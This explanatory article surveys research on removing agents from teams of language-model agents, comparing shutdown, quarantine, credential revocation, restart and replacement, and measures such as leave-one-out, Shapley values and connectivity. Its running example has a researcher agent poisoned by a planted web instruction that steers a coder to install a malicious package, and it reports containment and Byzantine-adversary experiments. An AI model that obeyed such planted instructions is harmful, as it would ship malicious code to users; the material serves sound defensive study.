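# What happens when individual agents are removed from a system of interacting AI agents

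## What counts as removing an agent, and how is the effect measured?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or message other agents. Organisations have begun to run agents in teams, and an operator sometimes has to remove one because it has started to produce harmful output or because a newer model is due to replace it. The observed effect on the remaining agents depends on how the operator removes it and on what is measured afterwards, since a team can keep finishing its work while a harmful instruction still circulates among its agents.

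For example, a team of four agents might have to add currency conversion to an online shop. An orchestrator splits the job into tasks, hands them out to the other agents, and collects their results. A researcher reads the documentation of an exchange-rate service and saves notes in a file store that all four agents can open. A coder writes the program from those notes. A tester runs the program and messages the coder when something breaks.

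This team is invented, but real ones are similar. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming team of a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer that shared one draft of the solution. Only the coder could change the draft and only the tester could run it, so the two had to exchange information for the work to advance. An agent's role is its job and the tools that go with it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists roles among the features that distinguish multi-agent systems, along with who can message whom and whether the agents keep a memory of earlier work.

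A system's communication graph shows which agents can message which others. Each agent is a node, and each channel between two agents is a link. In the example, the orchestrator is linked to each of the other three agents, and the coder and the tester are linked to each other. An agent's degree is its number of links, so the orchestrator has degree three, the coder and the tester each have degree two, and the researcher has degree one. Where messages run only one way, it helps to count incoming links (in-degree) and outgoing links (out-degree) separately. An agent with many more links than most others is a hub, though the term is not very useful in a team of four.

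The graph misses the coder's dependence on the researcher. The coder's program is based on the researcher's notes, but the notes travel through the file store, so no link joins the two agents. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system for agent teams that logs the files and messages each agent has read, because a bad file can move from one branch of a team to another even when the two branches have never exchanged messages.

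### Five ways to remove an agent

Removal means any intervention after which an agent no longer takes part in the system. Suppose the researcher agent has read a web page with a planted instruction, and its notes now include an instruction for the coder agent to install a malicious software package. The operator has five options, which differ in what they leave in place.

| Intervention | The researcher's process | Its links and credentials | Its memory and files | Its role in the team |
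| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | Ends | Links go dead; credentials may stay valid until someone cancels them | Files stay in the store | Empty |
| Quarantine | Pauses, or runs in isolation | Cut, but the operator can restore them | Kept for inspection | Empty for now |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Keeps running | Links may stay; access to outside systems ends | Kept | Filled, with fewer powers |
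| Restart from a clean state | Ends and starts again | Kept | Memory goes back to a clean version; shared files only if the operator rolls them back too | Filled by the same agent |
| Replacement | Ends, and another agent starts | Pass to the new agent | Depends on the handover | Filled by another agent |

Shutting down an agent may leave its written work in the system. The researcher stops sending messages, but the coder can still read the poisoned notes in the file store. Leftover records like these can still cause harm. In 42 of 62 runs in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a second agent repeated an unsafe action from the first agent's journal.

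Quarantine cuts an agent's links but keeps the agent and its records, so the operator can reverse it if the alarm was false. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes but does not test a version for groups, which would suspend every agent in the contaminated part of a workflow pending a review and let the clean parts continue. Zhan and colleagues tested their system, which has holds that an operator can lift and revocations that are permanent. Their "full quarantine" uses both, so it is harsher than quarantine as defined here.

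Credentials are the keys, tokens and permissions that let an agent act on outside systems. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) treats fast revocation as the main way to contain a suspected compromise. It also recommends keys that expire quickly, because they limit the loss even if revocation comes late. Revoking credentials counts as removing an agent only if it also cuts off the agent's access to its teammates. A research agent that has lost web access but can still message the orchestrator remains part of the team and can still mislead it.

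A restart keeps the agent but discards its recent history. In *PropGuard* (2026), a repair agent cleans the contaminated part of the source agent's state, such as its memory or a tool's output, and writes a new response to the original task. The system then replays the later steps from there. Replay can repeat a lot of work. Zhan and colleagues tried the rollback function of LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, which returns the whole workflow to a checkpoint from before the fault. In 18 runs with corrupted content, no harmful action got through after the alert. But a median of only 16% of the healthy work survived without being repeated, and the re-runs repeated 25 external actions, which can do damage if the action is, for example, sending a payment.

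Replacing an agent fills its role again, and can have a much smaller effect than removing it. When Lu and colleagues removed the orchestrator from teams that had one, the share of tasks solved fell by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over every combination of other absent agents. When they instead kept the orchestrator's instructions, tools and links and changed only its model, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B, the share generally changed by between -4 and +3 points. Both tests ran the altered team from the start of each task, so neither measured what happens when an agent disappears halfway through or a successor has to take over half-finished work.

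### A missing agent and a faulty agent

A missing agent sends nothing. A faulty agent is still present and sends something wrong, and its teammates may build on it.

Computer scientists have long distinguished computers that crash from computers that behave arbitrarily, including maliciously (a "Byzantine" fault). According to the summary of classic results in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a group of computers needs 2f + 1 members to keep agreeing when f of them crash, and 3f + 1 when f of them have Byzantine faults. Surviving one crash therefore takes three machines and surviving two takes five, while for Byzantine faults the numbers are four and seven. *The Six Sigma Agent* counts a language model's non-malicious mistakes as crashes, so it uses the smaller formula. That works if a trusted program counts the votes, because f wrong answers lose to f + 1 right ones, but a model that answers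 wrongly still casts a vote, unlike a crashed machine.

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question and the right answer wins three to two. If one of the three correct voters is absent, the margin falls by one vote and the result is a tie. If that voter is instead faulty and backs the wrong answer, the margin falls by two votes and the team loses three to two.

In a chain of work, by contrast, removing an agent can do more damage than leaving a faulty one in place. If a coder writes a buggy program, the tester can examine it and a second attempt may succeed, but without a coder there is no program to test. So the damage a faulty agent does in an experiment is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from removing it.

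Faults are also harder to notice. A silent agent triggers a timeout if the designers have set one, but a plausible wrong message may not trigger any alert. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested 15,882 faults in the communication between agents. Of these, 80.2% ended in task failure, and 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records went undetected. Because the researchers introduced the faults deliberately, the 80.2% figure doesn't show how often working systems fail.

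Most experiments on teams of language-model agents study faulty agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduces mistakes into the responses of agents that stay in the team. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tests how well a group tolerates Byzantine members, including ones at critical positions in the network. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used groups of seven in which two agents ran on a weaker model and one was an adversary that always claimed full confidence. The term "random agent failure" in *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can mislead, because an agent that fails in those experiments gives a random answer and remains in the discussion.

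Researchers have practical reasons for preferring faults to removal. A team without its orchestrator may not run at all. Some researchers then give it a score of zero, which, as Lu and colleagues point out, can confuse what the agent contributed to the task with what it did to keep the system running. An experimenter who removes a research agent must also decide whether the orchestrator waits for it, skips the research, or does the research itself, and the result depends on that choice. Injecting a fault requires no such decision, because the experimenter overwrites a message and leaves everything else unchanged. The experimenter can also set the fault rate anywhere between 0 and 1, while a team of four can only lose a quarter of its members at a time. Much of the earlier work, as Zhou and colleagues note, also grew out of concern about attacks, where the danger is an agent that sends harmful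 output.

One shortcut is to ask a language model to estimate how the team would have done without the agent, instead of removing it. Lu and colleagues checked such estimates against real removals on PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft-style crafting problems. The estimates disagreed with the real outcome in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed, so for now measuring the effect requires running the team without the agent. GPT-5.4's estimates were no better than those of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

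### Three measures that can disagree

The most obvious measure of a removal's effect is task performance, such as the share of programs that pass their tests. Even this requires deciding what the task is. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, changing the model behind the specialist doctor slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on a medical ethics test by 0.06.

Connectivity is a property of the communication graph alone. The usual measure is the size of the giant component, the largest set of agents that can all reach one another through links. In the software team it contains all four agents at the start. Without the researcher it has three members, which is everyone left. Without the orchestrator it has two, the coder and the tester, and the researcher stands alone. The denominator needs stating, because three agents are 75% of the original team and 100%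 of the remaining one. (In large networks the giant component can respond quite differently to random removal and to the removal of hubs.)

Defences can damage connectivity too. In the system of Lee and colleagues, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to a fixed number of the worst, so an agent with too few neighbours may have no answers left to read. The paper therefore requires the graph to be connected densely enough that, after all the discarding, at least one agent can still reach every other. This is a weaker requirement than a giant component, in which every agent can reach every other.

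The remaining measure is the spread of harm, which can be the number of agents that have adopted a harmful instruction or the number of harmful actions that reach the outside world. Zhan and colleagues count harmful actions, and consider a run clean if no protected action based on the corrupted data goes through after the alert.

If the researcher is shut down just after it saves its poisoned notes, the other three agents can still reach one another, so connectivity among them is complete. The coder has all it needs to finish the feature, so task performance hardly changes, but the shop goes live with the malicious package in it.

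Zhan and colleagues measured a conflict of this kind using the controls of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent preserved a median of 94% of the healthy work, but only 12 of 42 runs were clean. Cancelling every agent made all 42 runs clean but preserved none of the work. The workers were programs that followed fixed plans without a language model, so the figures are good evidence about the controls but provide no evidence about how a language-model agent adapts when a teammate disappears.

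### Resilience as a single number

Resilience is how much of its function a system keeps as disturbances grow. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a number. Let F(p) be the team's performance at disturbance level p, where p runs from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (the maximum). Then

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

The integral is the area under the curve of performance against disturbance. Dividing it by F(0), the undisturbed performance, gives that area as a fraction of what it would be if performance never declined. In *ResMAS*, p is the chance that an agent gives a random answer in any one round of discussion, so R measures tolerance of faulty agents. If p were instead the share of agents removed, with F(p) averaged over all the ways of removing that share, the resulting R would not be comparable. For example, performance must be zero when every agent is removed, but a team of agents that all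 answer at random still gets some multiple-choice questions right.

Since nobody can test every value of p, Zhou and colleagues test six and in effect join the points with straight lines:

R ≈ {0.2 × [F(0.2) + F(0.4) + F(0.6) + F(0.8)] + 0.1 × [F(0) + F(1)]} / F(0)

The six points divide the area under the curve into five strips, each 0.2 wide. A strip's area is its width times the average of F at its two edges, so each edge value is multiplied by 0.1. Each of the four inner values is an edge of two strips and gets a total weight of 0.2, while the two end values each get a weight of 0.1.

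Here are two invented teams, one strong and one weak:

| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F(p), strong team | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| F(p), weak team | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For the strong team the area is 0.2 × (0.76 + 0.68 + 0.52 + 0.32) + 0.1 × (0.80 + 0.12) = 0.548, and dividing by 0.80 gives R = 0.685. Averaged over all levels of disturbance, the team keeps 68.5% of its undisturbed performance.

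For the weak team the area is 0.264, and R = 0.264 / 0.30 = 0.88. The team solves fewer than a third of its tasks even when undisturbed and does not beat the strong team at any level of disturbance, yet it scores as much more resilient. This happens because R is divided by F(0), and a team that starts low has less room to fall. For example, a team that always guesses on four-option questions scores about 0.25 whatever happens to its members, so its R is 1.

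The areas before the division, 0.548 and 0.264, rank the teams in the order most operators would want. But the undivided area combines how good a team is with how well it holds up, so it is better to report both R and F(0). The two can also move in opposite directions in real systems. When Zhou and colleagues designed teams for accuracy instead of resilience, accuracy rose and R fell slightly.

R also gives every level of disturbance equal weight, including high values of p, where nearly every answer is random. Those values matter little to an operator who expects p to stay below 0.2. The strong team's R is only 0.685, but at p = 0.2 it still has 95% of its undisturbed performance.

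## What happens to a team's work when one agent is removed?

The resilience score R averages over many levels of disturbance, but an operator about to shut down one agent wants to know how that particular removal will affect the team's work. The effect depends mostly on whether another agent can do the same job. The work may stop if no other agent can, but the team may lose almost nothing if several can. Some teams do better with a member missing.

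### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out testing measures the cost directly. The experimenter runs the full team on a set of tasks, runs it again without one agent, and subtracts. If v(S) is the score of a team made up of the agents in S, and N is the full team, then

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive value means the team does worse without agent i, and a negative value means it does better. Testing every member of a team of n agents takes n + 1 sets of runs.

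Leave-one-out values can mislead when agents can do each other's work. Suppose a team has two coders, either of whom can write the program. The team scores 1 with at least one coder and 0 with neither. Removing either coder leaves the score at 1, so each gets a leave-one-out value of 0. If an operator took these values to mean that both coders were worthless and shut them both down, the score would fall to 0 because no one could write the program.

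The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a coalition, deals with this by looking at every possible subset of the team. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score rises when agent i joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

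The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and the fraction in front is the share of joining orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. With the two coders, whichever joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

If a tester joins the two coders, and the program counts as finished only once the tester has run it, leave-one-out gives the tester 1 and each coder 0. The tester's Shapley value is 2/3, because it completes the team unless it joins first, which happens in a third of the orders. Each coder gets 1/6, because a coder completes the team only by joining second, right after the tester, which happens in one of the six orders.

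Shapley values always add up to the full team's score minus the score of an empty team, so they are a sensible way to divide credit among agents. They don't predict what a single shutdown will do. Shutting down one of the coders today wouldn't lower the team's score, whatever that coder's Shapley value, and leave-one-out predicts this correctly. The Shapley value is more useful when other agents might also be missing, but computing it requires a score for every non-empty subset of agents, which means 31 teams for five agents and 1,023 for ten. Lu and colleagues averaged their figures for removing the orchestrator in a similar way.

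### A chain and a vote

How much one agent matters depends on how the team combines its members' work. Suppose five agents work in a chain, each needing the output of the one before, and each is available 95% of the time. If their outages are independent, all five are available in about 77% of runs (0.95⁵).

If the operator permanently removes one agent from a chain of five and nothing takes over a required step, no run finishes. If the agent's step was optional, such as a final check of the program's style, the remaining four agents finish 81% of runs. Removing an agent can therefore make a chain more dependable, though the team loses the check and misses the problems it would have caught.

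If every agent in the chain has an equally dependable standby that fails independently, each step is available 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time and the chain finishes 98.8% of runs. Removing one of the ten agents lowers that figure to 94.1%, still much higher than the original chain's completion rate with no agents missing.

In a vote, every member does the same job. Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

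With four voters, at least three are right 65.2% of the time and the vote is tied 26.5% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the team gets half of the tied questions right, for a total of 78.4%. Losing one voter lowers the team's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.

Removing a second voter doesn't change the team's accuracy, because three voters are also right 78.4% of the time. A fourth vote can change the result only by turning a two-to-one majority into a tie, and this helps exactly as often as it hurts. Leave-one-out would therefore give every member of the team of four a score of zero, even though one voter alone would be right only 70% of the time.

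If the fifth voter in the original team is faulty and right only 30% of the time, the team of five is right 73.1% of the time, and removing that voter raises accuracy to 78.4%. The fifth vote only matters when the other four are tied, so the fifth voter helps if it beats a coin toss and hurts if it doesn't. (An operator who knew how bad this voter was could also reverse its vote, which would make it right 70% of the time and bring the team back to 83.7%.)

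These calculations are about idealised agents. Real teams usually combine both patterns. In a star, for example, interchangeable workers all depend on one orchestrator. Members of real teams can also adapt when a teammate is missing.

### Removing a specialist

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) tested a team close to a chain. The system answers questions such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. An orchestrator directs four specialist agents: one clarifies the question, one finds a public dataset, one writes and runs the analysis code, and one writes the report. The researchers removed one specialist at a time and left the orchestrator to fill the gap. They used five underlying models and 50 questions. A language-model judge compared each report with the full team's without being told which was which.

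The agents that find and analyse the data mattered most. When either one was removed, the team often produced no meaningful output, according to the judge's explanations. Without the clarifying agent or the report writer, the team still produced a report, though it was less detailed or less consistent. The paper reports 243 to 280 complete failures when the data-finding or analysis agent was removed. Each removal covered at most 250 reports, so some reports must have been counted more than once.

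The main measure was the full team's win rate, where 50% means the removal made no difference. On completeness, the full team won 80 to 100% of comparisons when the analysis agent was missing and 82 to 100% when the data-finding agent was missing. For this criterion, the judge is instructed to decide which report better covers "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions". Those are the four specialists' jobs, so the criterion favours the full team.

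On factual consistency, the win rate of reports written with the analysis agent over those written without it ranged from 96% for GPT OSS 120B to 42% for GPT-4o Mini. The 42% means that the judge leaned towards the reports written without the agent, so it doesn't support Montazeri and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-4o Mini depends on the agent for factual accuracy. With only 50 questions, the difference from 50% could also be due to chance, so the safest reading is that removing the agent made no clear difference to factual consistency for this model.

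The reduced teams lost to the full team about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Across difficulty levels, the full team won 86 to 92% of comparisons against the team without the analysis agent, and 84 to 94% against the team without the data-finding agent. This makes sense if every question needs the steps these agents perform. Win rates don't measure how much worse the reports were, though, since a slightly worse report counts the same as an empty one.

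The agents in *MAS-KCL* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) are less essential. The system maps which school topics depend on which others. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate maps, alters them, and retains the best. Three agents adjust the search as it runs. The Game Agent sets how many of the best candidates survive, and two feedback agents influence which links the search adds or deletes. If one agent is removed, the search still runs, but less well.

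The researchers measured loss, where lower is better. Removing any one agent raised it by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, from 27.3% to between 29.6% and 30.3%. Removing all three raised it by 10.6 points, which is more than the three separate rises added together. The average hides large differences between the three datasets:

| Dataset | Loss, full team | Rise without Game Agent | Rise without positive feedback agent | Rise without negative feedback agent | Sum of the three rises | Rise without all three |
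| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPR-RWD | 33.1% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| LPR-RWD1 | 22.3% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| LPR-RWD2 | 26.5% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Comparing the last two columns is a simple test for redundancy. If the agents were perfect substitutes, like the two coders, removing any one of them would do no damage, and all the damage would appear only when the last one was removed. If the team needed every agent to function, removing any one would do as much damage as removing them all, so the sum of the individual losses would be three times the total loss.

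On LPR-RWD, the remaining agents mostly compensate when one is removed, so testing agents one at a time would badly understate what they do together. On LPR-RWD2, the agents seem to depend on one another somewhat. This second result is less certain because the full system's loss on that dataset had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs.

### Removing a debater

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own. A majority vote then decides the result. In *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran debates with and without particular members. The strong agents used GPT-3.5 and the weak ones used Baichuan2-7B, both now several generations old.

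In teams of three, four or five agents with one weak member, removing a strong agent lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. Removing the weak agent raised accuracy in seven of nine. The clearest gains were in writing short biographies of computer scientists, where accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Removing the same kind of agent can greatly lower one team's score and have no measurable effect on another's, depending on the teammates. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a team of two strong and two weak agents scored 59.0%. Removing one strong agent cut this to 32.4%, because the two weak agents then outnumbered the remaining strong one. Removing one agent from a team of four strong agents changed the score from 68.5% to 69.4%, a difference well within the noise. So an operator can't assume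 that an agent's value in one team carries over to another.

Re-running the debate for every missing agent is expensive, mainly because each agent reads all the others' answers in every round. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, Q the length of the question and R the length of a typical answer, both in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). By Cui and colleagues' count, a new debate without one agent uses

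(N − 1) × [ Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT ]

tokens. Their cheaper method, IntrospecLOO, leaves the original debate as it was and adds one round at the end, in which the other agents each get an instruction to disregard one agent's responses and update their answers. If that instruction has length C, the extra round uses (N − 1) × (C + R) tokens. With five agents, three rounds, questions and answers of 200 tokens, and an instruction of 50 tokens, the new debate uses 8,000 tokens and the extra round 1,000.

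The estimate is often close, but it is sometimes wrong about whether the team's score rises or falls. In the 18 comparisons with one weak agent, the estimated score moved in the same direction as the score in the real debate 14 times. In one of the exceptions, a team of three solving school maths problems, actually removing a strong agent lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.7%, while the estimate was 81.1%.

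In IntrospecLOO, the other agents have already read the excluded agent's arguments, so the method does not really test that agent's absence. They may have adopted those arguments in answers that they now treat as their own. The estimate is probably least reliable for the most persuasive agents, whose ideas are hardest to separate from everyone else's. IntrospecLOO could still help choose, with little compute, which agents to remove in a real leave-one-out test.

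### Teams that do better with fewer agents

The debates show that removing a weak agent can help. *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically looks for such agents and drops them from individual rounds of a discussion. On one physics question, it dropped a historian agent from the first round and a general expert from the second. This is milder than what an operator would mean by removal, because an agent that misses one round can take part in another.

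The method works as follows.

1. Each round of discussion gets its own communication graph. Every possible link starts with a weight of 0.5, which is the chance that the link is present when the program draws a graph.
2. The program draws 10 or 20 graphs from these weights, runs the team on training questions with each one, and raises the weights of links that tend to appear in successful graphs.
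3. For each agent, the program adds up the weights of its incoming and outgoing links in that round. It then drops the agents with the lowest totals, usually 10 or 20% of them.
4. The program resets the remaining weights and trains them again, this time with a penalty that favours simpler patterns of communication.
5. It deletes the weakest 10 or 20% of the remaining links, and draws the final graph from the rest.

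Step 2 can't calculate directly how a small change in a weight affects the team's score, because the score comes from running language models. It uses an estimate instead:

change in weights = 0.1 × (1/M) × Σ μ(G) × ∇ log p(G)

M is the number of graphs drawn, μ(G) is the team's score with graph G, and p(G) is the chance of drawing G under the current weights. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log p(G) makes G more likely, and multiplying by the score makes higher-scoring graphs change the weights more. The process needs only 40 training questions per benchmark.

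AgentDropout used 21.6% fewer prompt tokens (the text models read) and 18.4% fewer completion tokens (the text they write) than AgentPrune, an earlier method that removes links but keeps every agent. AgentDropout also scored 1.14 points higher on average across three models. It outscored the full team by 3.0 points with the small model Llama3-8B, 0.8 with Qwen2.5-72B, and 1.0 with DeepSeek-V3.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters which agents are dropped by choosing them at random and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. With Llama3-8B, the full team averaged 65.7% over six benchmarks. Pruning links without dropping any agents gave 66.1%. Pruning links and dropping agents at random gave 66.7%, while pruning links and dropping the agents with the lowest weights gave 68.7%. Choosing agents by weight instead of at random therefore raised the average by 2 points, but even random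 dropping did not lower it.

Larger cuts also did little harm. At a dropout rate of 80% for both agents and links, the team scored 66.0%, about the same as the full team, and used less than a fifth as many prompt tokens.

A likely reason is that the full team had little advantage over a single agent. A single Llama3-8B agent instructed to reason step by step scored 65.6%, almost exactly the same as the full team. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a single agent without that instruction scored 53.3%, and the full team scored 49.2%. In these benchmarks each agent can attempt the whole question by itself, so the results are weak evidence about a team like the one in *PublicAgent*, where one agent finds the data that the next one needs.

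Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the effect of adding agents rather than removing them. They compared teams of one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent wrote the final answer. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the team grew. With models of about 70 billion parameters, it tended to rise and then fall.

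Bigger teams also produce longer conversations, which models can lose track of. Li and colleagues therefore added neutral filler so that teams of every size had the same amount of text to read. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four, and 64.7% with eight. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the work of coordinating, such as handling repeated information and conflicting reasoning.

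The sample was small, with 17 questions per subject and three repeats, so the drop on abstract algebra between four agents and eight amounts to four answers out of 51. Like Lu and colleagues' tests, the study didn't cover an agent leaving mid-task. Still, its results suggest that removing one agent from a large team of identical agents won't necessarily make the team worse.

Some of the surplus agents may contribute nothing. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li on a "bystander effect", in which agents go along with the group even when their own reasoning has reached the correct answer. Such an agent adds a vote but no information, so removing it should do little damage. Having agents commit to an answer before they see the others' might help more.

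### When agents make the same mistakes

The voting calculation assumed that the agents' mistakes were independent. This is doubtful for agents that use the same model, and even agents on different models may share training data, instructions, or a source document. An error in a shared document reaches every voter, so adding voters doesn't help correct it.

Suppose again that five voters are each right 70% of the time, but on half of the questions, chosen at random, they all give the same answer. The team is right 70% of the time on those questions and 83.7% on the others, for an average of 76.8%. With four voters, the average is 74.2%. Removing a voter now lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, about half as much as before. If all five always gave the same answer, removing one would not change the team's accuracy, but the team would be no more accurate than a single agent.

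A small leave-one-out value may mean that the other agents are good enough to cover for the missing one, or that they are all copying the same answer, right or wrong. Checking how often the agents fail on the same questions helps to tell these apart. A team whose agents copy the same answer is also more exposed to common-cause failures, such as a provider outage, which can disable every agent at once.

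*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy with three different models. Each model read the European Chemicals Agency's web pages on nine substances, ten times per substance, and listed the official hazard codes. A program then kept every code that a majority of the models reported. On the seven substances with more than one code, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70, and the majority vote in 1 of 70.

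The vote protected the team against its weaker members but didn't make it more accurate than its best member, GPT-5-mini. On accuracy, an operator would have no clear reason to choose the team over GPT-5-mini alone. But the operator may not know in advance which model is best, and the vote is a hedge against choosing badly.

The study contains only weak evidence on whether the models' errors were independent. If they were, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's came from three others. Even if each model's problem substances were random, there would have been a 4 in 7 chance that they didn't overlap.

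Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated how shared errors would affect the vote. Their upper estimate of its failure rate was 6.1% if none of the failures of the best agent, GPT-5-mini, came from a cause affecting all three agents, and 7.1% if all of them did. This small increase is weak evidence that shared errors do little harm. GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed, so even all of its failures add little. The calculation also treats the two weaker models' other failures as independent, although errors shared by those two would outvote GPT-5-mini.

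The program that counts the votes can fail too, and it has no backup. If it fails with probability c, and the agents' votes produce a wrong result with probability w, the system fails with probability c + (1 − c)w. Adding agents cannot bring this below c. In the chemical test, a counter that failed 5% of the time would have cancelled most of the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

The vote failed only once, when an agent was absent. A server error stopped Gemini's answer from arriving, and with two voters left, the program counted a code only if both reported it. Qwen missed a code that GPT-5-mini had reported, so the team missed it too. With all three agents voting, a single omission could never decide the result, so it is worth testing a voting rule with a member missing before relying on it.

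## How does the arrangement of a team change the damage?

The same six agents can work in a line, report to one orchestrator, or all message one another. The layout affects which agents lose contact when one is removed, and how far a faulty agent's mistakes spread. A layout that limits one kind of damage can make the other worse.

### What the loss of one agent disconnects

The examples here are five layouts of six agents, with messages running both ways along every link. A chain links each agent to the next, and a ring also links the two ends. A star links one hub to the other five agents, called leaves. The hierarchy has an orchestrator above two team leaders, one with two workers and the other with one. A complete graph links every agent to every other.

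| Layout | Links | Worst agent to lose | Largest connected group after that loss | Average over all six possible losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 5 | Either of the middle two | 3 | 4.0 |
| Star | 5 | The hub | 1 | 4.3 |
| Hierarchy | 5 | The orchestrator or the leader with two workers | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 5 | 5.0 |
| Complete graph | 15 | Any | 5 | 5.0 |

The chain, the star and the hierarchy have no loops, so there is only one route between any two agents. Removing an agent with d links therefore always leaves d separate pieces. Losing the end of a chain (one link) disconnects no other agents, while losing the hub of the star (five links) leaves five agents that can't reach one another. The star still has the best average of the three, because five of its six agents have only one link.

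For a team to stay connected after any single loss, every agent needs at least two links, since an agent with one link is cut off when its only neighbour goes. Each link joins two agents, so six agents with two links each need six links in total, and a ring meets the requirement with the fewest links possible. A ring of twenty agents needs 20 links, while a complete graph of twenty needs 190. The extra links keep the remaining agents connected however many are lost, whereas a six-agent ring that loses two opposite members splits into two pairs with no route between them.

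The direction of the links also affects the damage. If messages travel only clockwise round the ring, removing one agent leaves a one-way chain in which no two agents can each reach the other, so the giant component shrinks from six agents to one.

These calculations concern only connectivity, not whether the remaining agents can finish the work.

### A second route for lost messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* provides the closest experimental evidence on missing agents, from tests in which a message never arrives. The sender is still running, but the agent waiting for the message is in much the same position as if the sender were missing.

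The researchers compared three small layouts. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" layout is the same chain with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In the hierarchy, a supervisor both gives the worker its task and judges the worker's evidence.

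Across all the faults tested, including corrupted and late messages, the team with the extra link completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. Changing the layout also mattered more than changing the model. Among faulted runs that could be matched across every layout and model, adding the extra link rescued 19 to 27% of failures, while switching the model rescued less than 5%.

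Nearly all of the benefit came when the worker's finished evidence got lost on its way to be checked. In that case, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66.5 percentage points. When the lost message was the original request or the result of a tool call, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 points, because the worker never produced evidence to deliver. This suggests that a second route helps if an intermediary disappears, or if a worker disappears after handing over its work. If the worker disappears earlier, the team needs another worker.

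Requesting a result again sometimes works as well as having a second route. On web administration tasks, the agents called their tools repeatedly. A tool's result got lost in 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy. A later result arrived in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without a later result all failed.

The extra link helped less when the evidence arrived corrupted than when it didn't arrive at all. With corrupted evidence, the link raised success by 41 to 42 points, even though it still delivered an uncorrupted copy.

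### Faulty workers in chains, flat teams and hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, covers six existing systems of two to five agents. Two are chains, two are flat teams whose members message one another, and two are hierarchies. One worker in each system was faulty but not removed.

The researchers created faults either by rewriting the worker's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or, without changing the worker, by using a language model to corrupt a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. The teams wrote short programs, solved arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

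With faults, the average score fell by 5.5 points out of 100 in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the flat teams, and 23.7 in the chains. Without faults, the three layouts scored within three points of one another on the same model, so different starting scores don't explain the gaps.

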